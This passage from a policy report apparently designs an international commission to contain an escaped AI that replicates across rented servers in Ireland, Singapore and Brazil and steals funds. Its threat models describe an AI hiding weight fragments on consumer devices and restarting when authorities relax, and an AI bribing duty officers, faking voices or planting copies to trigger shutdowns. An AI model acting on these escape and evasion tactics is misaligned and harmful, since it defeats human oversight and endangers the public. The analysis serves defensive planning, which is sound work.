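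A commission modeled on the IAEA would share its weaknesses. The IAEA depends on the Security Council for enforcement, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) observes that states with a veto can protect themselves and their allies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that nuclear inspectors have established ways to verify their findings, while nobody has an equivalent for AI capabilities. The lack of verification methods is a strong objection to a body that must judge whether a new model is dangerous. The objection is weaker after an escape, because inspectors then mostly need to know whether a server holds a particular model, and they can compare it with the developer's copy.

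The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, in a monitored facility. An Executive Council would govern the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet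 have the political will for this.

The draft would do little in the worked case even if governments adopted it. It mainly restricts training new models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of existing ones would require more invasive measures. Each copy of the AI might well run on fewer than 16 chips, which their owners could keep anywhere.

Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body that is independent of developers and of any single country, and think philanthropists could pay for it now. It would watch for rogue AIs but give no orders. For detection, they most trust monitoring traffic to the few companies that run advanced models for customers. The AI in the worked case has its own weights and might never send such traffic, so the body would need help from the hosts.

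Finland, Norway and their partners want a new institution to oversee the most advanced AI. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, their proposal also includes common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. Stanciuc reports that Yoshua Bengio went further at the Security Council and asked for licensing. Licensing could also help in responding to an escaped model if licences required developers to keep the means of recognising their own models and to answer a commission's calls at night.

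### Seven powers

The decisions from detecting a rogue AI to ending the emergency seem to require seven powers. Somebody already holds most of them, but usually only within one country.

| Power | Who holds it now | What could give it to a commission |
|---|---|---|
| Compel reports and evidence | Courts, prosecutors and some regulators, each in their own country | A treaty, plus a law in each member state that binds developers, hosts and payment firms |
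| Declare an emergency | Each government, for its own territory | A treaty with a defined trigger |
| Direct hosts and payment firms | Courts and police; the firms themselves, under their own contracts | National laws that give effect to the commission's orders, or contracts that firms sign in advance |
| Inspect | Police, usually with a warrant | A treaty right of access, or a clause in the host's contract |
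| Call on states for help or force | Any state can ask for help; the Security Council can authorise force | A standing agreement for help; only the Security Council for force |
| Negotiate with the AI | Nobody, on behalf of all the countries involved | A mandate that lists what the commission may offer |
| End the emergency | Nobody, for the case as a whole | The same treaty, with a separate panel to decide |

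Without compulsory reporting, the commission might never learn that it had a case, because the hosts, the bank and the developer each hold only part of the evidence. A good treaty would also protect whistleblowers. The MIRI draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting a violation, and would offer them asylum. The main objection is that the commission would hold many private records and trade secrets. It should therefore have to name the incident and the firm when it demands evidence, and ask only for what would identify the AI, its servers and its money.

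A declaration of emergency should unlock the stronger powers, so the criteria for declaring one have to be narrow. The UN's scientific panel defines loss of control broadly, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Its definition could cover a coding agent that ignored its user for ten minutes, so a commission should also have to find that copies are running in at least two countries and that no single company can stop them all. The worked case would qualify, but the attack on Hugging Face would not, since OpenAI could end its own runs. Companies would still object that a mistaken declaration could ruin them. The commission could reduce this danger, and avoid alerting the AI, by keeping the declaration confidential at first.

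The power to direct hosts and payment firms would make the greatest difference, because it would let them all act at the same moment. The European Union already has a similar power for terrorist content. Since 2022, an authority in one member state has been able to order a host in another to remove it within an hour. The host's own country then has 72 hours to review the order. Extending this power to servers and bank accounts would rightly alarm civil liberties groups, because a government that disliked a newspaper could claim that the newspaper's server was running a rogue AI. The commission should therefore name the server in each order and explain how investigators matched it to the AI.

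In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, as law that American courts could enforce. So an American official would probably have to turn each of the commission's orders into a domestic one. Contracts might avoid this step. Since 1999, companies that register web addresses have agreed by contract to carry out private panels' decisions in trademark disputes. Hosting companies could similarly agree to suspend a customer at the commission's request, and put this in their terms of service.

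A commission would need to inspect machines to confirm what was running on them and whether the host had turned it off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) distinguishes the IAEA's routine inspections from special ones, which the agency may start when it lacks adequate information. Special inspections would be more useful here, because a routine visit to a data centre is unlikely to coincide with an escape. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but the United States and China must both approve the inspection first, so either could block an inspection of itself. This is almost the reverse of the chemical weapons rule. Even 24 hours is too long for software, so the host would have to copy the server before inspectors arrived. Laboratories and military agencies would worry about exposing secrets, so the treaty should limit inspectors to checking whether a machine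 holds the escaped model.

The commission should be able to call for engineers, spare computing power and forensic teams, which a standing agreement could promise in advance. It should not be able to call for force on its own authority. The MIRI draft goes much further and would let any member sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities as a last resort, if there were credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also authorises attacks on countries outside the agreement. A treaty cannot do this, because those countries have not consented and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

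A single negotiator could make an offer on behalf of Ireland, Singapore, Brazil and the United States if the four countries had agreed beforehand on the limits of that offer. Storing the AI's weights might be an acceptable offer, but money would not be. The negotiator should have no power to lift a freeze or restart a server, in case the AI persuades them to do so.

Ending the emergency may be the hardest power to use well. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that lifting restrictions after containment alone puts everyone back where they started. He imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the authorities seem to have relaxed. Publicly announcing that the emergency was over could then bring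 the AI back. But nobody can prove that no copy survives, so a commission that waited for proof would never give up its powers. It would be better to lift the orders in stages, and to let people who had no part in declaring the emergency decide when.

### Matching measures to severity

Gruetzemacher offers a scale that a commission could use to decide how far to go. It has three classes of severity and two columns of measures. If an AI deliberately resists people, officials would approve increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If the cause is an accident, such as many agents interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise, circuit-breakers would work automatically and reset easily, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. The last column below is a suggestion for a commission, not part of his scale.

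| Class | Against an AI that resists | After an accident | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; a countering AI | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; human checkpoints | Duty officers, for named servers and accounts only |
| 1: major limits on infrastructure | Shutting down networks or computing; a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing up national networks | The commission's council, with the consent of each country affected |
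| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and production despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries; severing links between them | National governments, without any power for the commission |

The scale is useful for reminding officials that a response can do more damage than the AI. Gruetzemacher thinks Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage its measures would cause.

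The worked case fits the scale badly. Disconnecting three rented servers is a minor, Class 0 measure, but doing it in three countries at once requires a coordinated international response, which the scale puts in Class 1 alongside the shutdown of whole networks. A commission would need a scale that rated the number of countries separately from the harshness of the measures. Class 0 is also hard to reconcile with Gruetzemacher's definition of loss of control, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. His example of a Class 0 event is one that the developer can trivially stop.

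His threshold is also risky if officials apply it to damage already done. Suppose that disconnecting a cloud region would cost $2 billion and that the AI has stolen only $60 million. Officials who counted only the theft would wait, but if there is a one in ten chance that the AI will cause $50 billion of damage next week, the expected loss is $5 billion and the shutdown is cheaper. Officials should compare the cost of a measure with the future harm it would prevent, even though estimates of that harm will be much less certain than figures for past damage.

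Escalating one step at a time also works poorly against an AI that can copy itself, because each mild step warns it about the next and gives it time to make copies. The idea of an escalation ladder comes from nuclear strategy, where the steps are partly meant to warn the opponent. A commission should instead start with every easily reversible measure at once and be very slow to use any others. For example, it could suspend servers immediately, since they can be restarted the next morning, but it should be very reluctant to cut power that a hospital depends on, because patients could die.

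In the first few hours, officials may be unable to tell an accident from deliberate resistance, and Gruetzemacher's scale does not cover detection. He is also inconsistent about releasing an AI program to counter a rogue AI, which the scale lists among the mildest measures but a footnote assigns to Class 1. Vermeer warns that a government might lose control of such a program, so no duty officer should be able to release one.

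Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic triggers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would be so harmful. But he also makes the most worrying suggestion, that protocols might have to shut down infrastructure by default if nobody can reach the people who control it. An attacker could then black out a country by cutting its communications, so no commission should have any part in such a system.

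### Three models

An **advisory** commission would collect reports, declare an emergency and recommend what governments should do. States could create it quickly, perhaps without a treaty. It would resemble the World Health Organization, and a country such as Brazil could ignore its recommendations.

Under an **advance-consent** model, states would pass laws before any emergency requiring their own officials or companies to carry out certain orders from the commission. A Brazilian host would then disconnect the server because Brazilian law required it. This avoids most sovereignty problems, since each state has consented and can limit its consent to particular measures. However, dozens of parliaments would have to pass compatible laws, and some would add exceptions that an AI could exploit.

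A **direct-action** commission would have its own engineers and access to hosts' systems, so it could disconnect a server without asking anyone. It would be the fastest of the three but also the most dangerous, because anyone who stole its credentials could turn off servers around the world. Few governments would accept that, and cloud companies would be right to resist it.

The MIRI draft combines features of all three. Its technical body can order a pause in a training run, its members must enforce the rules at home, and each member may attack violators directly. For a rogue AI, advance consent to a short list of reversible measures is probably the best compromise, because it would make the response much faster without giving an international body control of anyone's machines.

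### Votes, vetoes and a duty officer

Unanimous decisions get harder as a body grows. If each of n members must approve an order, and each does so in time with probability p, the order passes with probability

p^n

If every member must approve an order and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so in time, a two-member council would pass 90 per cent of orders, but a 15-member council would pass only 46 per cent. Real votes are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Scher and colleagues keep their Executive Council small for the same reason, arguing that an agreement is more responsive if fewer parties have to approve changes.

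But a council of two would leave out Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, whose servers the AI is using. IPS Journal complains that nobody from the Global South, apart from government representatives, spoke when the Security Council discussed AI. The AI might also prefer to run in a country that had no say in the rules and no reason to help. Any state that passes the necessary laws should be able to join, and the members should elect a smaller council for fixed terms to make the urgent decisions.

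The United States and China would want permanent seats, and refusing them would be foolish. American membership would matter in the worked case mainly for the developer's evidence and the money, since none of the three servers is in the United States. Chinese membership would matter if the model or one of the hosts were Chinese. Neither should have a veto over the whole response. A better concession would be to let any member refuse to carry out an order on its own territory if it gives written reasons within a few hours. China could then protect a server in Shanghai but could not stop Ireland from disconnecting one in Dublin. This would leave smaller gaps in the response than a veto would, though some would be where they would do the most harm.

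Someone must be able to act before the council meets. The MIRI draft lets its Director-General make urgent changes to some technical limits, which lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. Thirty days is far too long to keep servers shut down on one person's decision. Instead, two duty officers from different countries could share the power to suspend named servers, preserve their contents and freeze named accounts. Their orders might last 12 hours, then lapse unless a majority of the council confirmed them. The council's own orders might last 14 days, and it would need fresh evidence to renew them.

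An expiry date on an order protects innocent customers, but a deadlocked vote could then let the AI back online. Gruetzemacher's idea of a "safe mode" would help. If an order lapsed, the host could return the customer's files and restart the machine, but keep it off the network until someone had checked it. This would inconvenience an innocent customer, but less than a longer shutdown would.

Secrecy is necessary until everyone has acted, but afterwards it can be used to hide mistakes. The commission should have to publish each order within, say, 30 days, removing only details that would help another AI or a criminal. A reviewer with full access could check the removals. The MIRI draft requires its technical body to give the United States and China all its information, unfiltered. That may reassure the two governments, but a Brazilian bank would hesitate to report a security flaw to a body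 that had to pass it on to both countries' intelligence agencies.

### Appeals, compensation and capture

A person or company that loses a server or an account should be able to appeal to judges who did not approve the order. The appeal should not suspend the order for the first few days, or the AI's front company would appeal immediately to halt it. If the judges need to hear secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer could argue for the appellant. After the Kadi litigation, the UN appointed an ombudsperson to review requests from people on its terrorism list. The ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the states on the sanctions committee unanimously disagree or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. A commission could adopt a simpler process in which its judges make the final decision.

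The treaty would also have to say who pays for mistakes, because international bodies normally have immunity from lawsuits. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people, and American courts dismissed a victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. Members of a commission could pay into a fund that compensates people promptly under fixed rules. A small online shop that takes $20,000 a day would be owed at most $10,000 for a 12-hour shutdown, so the fund could pay a hundred such shops for $1 million. Stopping a developer's main service could cost $100 million a day in revenue if the model brings in $36.5 billion a year, which is a good reason not to let duty officers make that decision.

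A state could capture the commission through its budget or staff. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council's members pay for the coalition and appoint the Director-General, whom they can recall at any time. That suits a body whose main purpose is to let two rivals verify each other's behaviour. But the head of an emergency commission will sometimes have to tell a powerful government that one of its companies has lost control of an AI, so the head should be removable only for misconduct.

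Companies present a subtler problem, because the people best able to recognise a model usually work for its developer or a competitor. A commission would need their help, but it could require two independent experts to confirm a match, and it could bar a competitor's employees from any decision to shut down a service. Bollinger and colleagues think the most effective step governments and donors could take towards independent monitoring is to provide lasting funding from outside the industry.

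The AI could also try to capture the commission. It could bribe a duty officer, imitate the officer's voice or plant a copy of its weights on a hospital's server to provoke a shutdown. Orders should therefore require physical security keys held by two people, and every host should call back on a known number before it obeys. The commission's analysts would need AI to read the evidence, as the METR and Redwood team did in July, but they should avoid relying on any model related to the one they were pursuing. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit-breaker disconnect the system by default. That may be right for a server running an experimental agent, but at a hospital it would let an attacker cause a shutdown by damaging the switch.

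### The case against any commission

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, published an early case against a global authority. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called control by such an authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argued that countries would not agree on which harms mattered most, and that few would give up a capability their adversaries were developing. Even if they agreed, inspectors would find software much harder to track than missiles and drones. He also feared that a global regime would hold back useful inventions, restrict liberties and create hostility between states. He preferred constant communication and solutions improvised as problems arose.

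Much of this is persuasive against a body that decides who may build AI, but less so against one that deals only with escaped systems. Ireland and Brazil can disagree about whether AI threatens humanity and still want to stop software that is robbing their citizens. Neither would lose a strategic advantage by turning it off. A government might feel differently if it thought the rogue AI was damaging only its enemies, or if the AI had come from its own army.

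Improvised responses have a mixed record. Police took down the Emotet botnet without a commission, but it took years of work. OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to connect their investigations, even though both were trying to help. An agreement on whom to call and what a host will do would still let responders improvise the rest.

Thierer's point about enforcement is harder to answer. An AI that can run on ordinary rented machines will look for a country outside the treaty or a host that doesn't check its customers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds similar doubts about an IAEA for AI. Critics mention the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the importance of private companies. They also point out that no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. A commission that covered most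 large hosts would still be useful because the AI would have fewer places to go, but it could not guarantee stopping every copy.

The United States opposes new global structures for AI. It even argued against the UN's scientific panel, which can only publish assessments, according to Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026). It is therefore unlikely to soon join a commission that could give it orders. It might still accept a contract between hosts, or an arrangement under which an American official decides whether to carry out each request.

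China is more welcoming to new institutions, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But its statements on AI insist on respect for national sovereignty, and it has not offered to let foreign inspectors or an international duty officer turn off a Chinese server. Both governments might be more willing to join a body that could act against criminals' servers but had no authority over their own laboratories.

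Governments can move faster after a shock, which is the best reply to claims that a treaty would take decades. IPS Journal cites the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries set up in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. The example also suggests that the shock has to come first. That is a reason to write the rules now, before anyone is frightened enough to accept a commission with unlimited powers.

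### The first 72 hours

Suppose the developer reports the escape at hour 0 and gives the commission a reliable way to recognise the AI. All four countries are members, as is the country where the stablecoin's issuer is based. The AI starts one new copy a day. The times below are guesses and are rather generous to all three models.

| Time | Advisory | Advance consent | Direct action |
|---|---|---|---|
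| Hour 3 | Staff match the model to the three servers and warn the governments in confidence | Staff make the match and call the duty officers | Staff make the match, disconnect all three servers and freeze the money |
| Hour 6 | Ireland and Singapore are ready to act; Brazil's host wants a court order | On the duty officers' order, the hosts, bank and issuer all act in the same minute | Engineers look for further copies |
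| Hour 18 | Officials argue about whether to wait for Brazil | The council confirms the order, or it lapses | The council reviews what the engineers did |
| Hour 24 | The AI starts a fourth copy | The hosts search for related customers | Lawyers ask who authorised the entry into each system |
| Hour 48 | Brazil gets its court order and everyone acts, but a fifth copy is starting | Police question the nominee and contractors | The same |
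| Hour 72 | Two copies are still running on unknown servers | Judges hear the first appeals | Judges hear the first appeals |

The advisory commission does better than no commission because all four governments have the same evidence within hours. Its weakness is the wait for Brazil. If the issuer freezes the $25 million on the first day, the AI learns that someone has found it and may copy itself faster. If the issuer waits until hour 48, the AI can keep spending and its victims keep losing money. The commission can recommend either course, but the issuer and the governments may each choose differently.

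Direct action is only three hours faster than advance consent. If the AI makes one new copy a day, saving three hours prevents an average of one-eighth of a copy, a small benefit in exchange for giving an international body the means to enter cloud companies' systems. The three hours would matter more if the AI copied itself every ten minutes, since it could start 18 copies in that time. But at that speed, even a commission that could act directly would be too late by hour 3, and the hosts' own automatic checks would have to catch the AI first.

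Advance consent can fail in ordinary ways. Brazil might use its right to refuse, and the Brazilian copy would then keep running, as it does under the advisory model. If the issuer were based in a country outside the treaty, five-eighths of the AI's money might stay out of reach. At hour 6 the Irish host might disconnect a clinic's booking system that shares a machine with the AI. The duty officers should ask the host about other customers before giving the order, and the fund would have to compensate the clinic if they forgot.

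Under either of the faster models, the known servers are off by hour 72, and the council's order has about 12 days left. The commission should use that time to look for a fourth host, starting with the payments the Wyoming company and the AI's wallet made before the freeze. If those payments lead to a country that hasn't joined, the commission will have to ask for help, with no more authority than the FBI has today.
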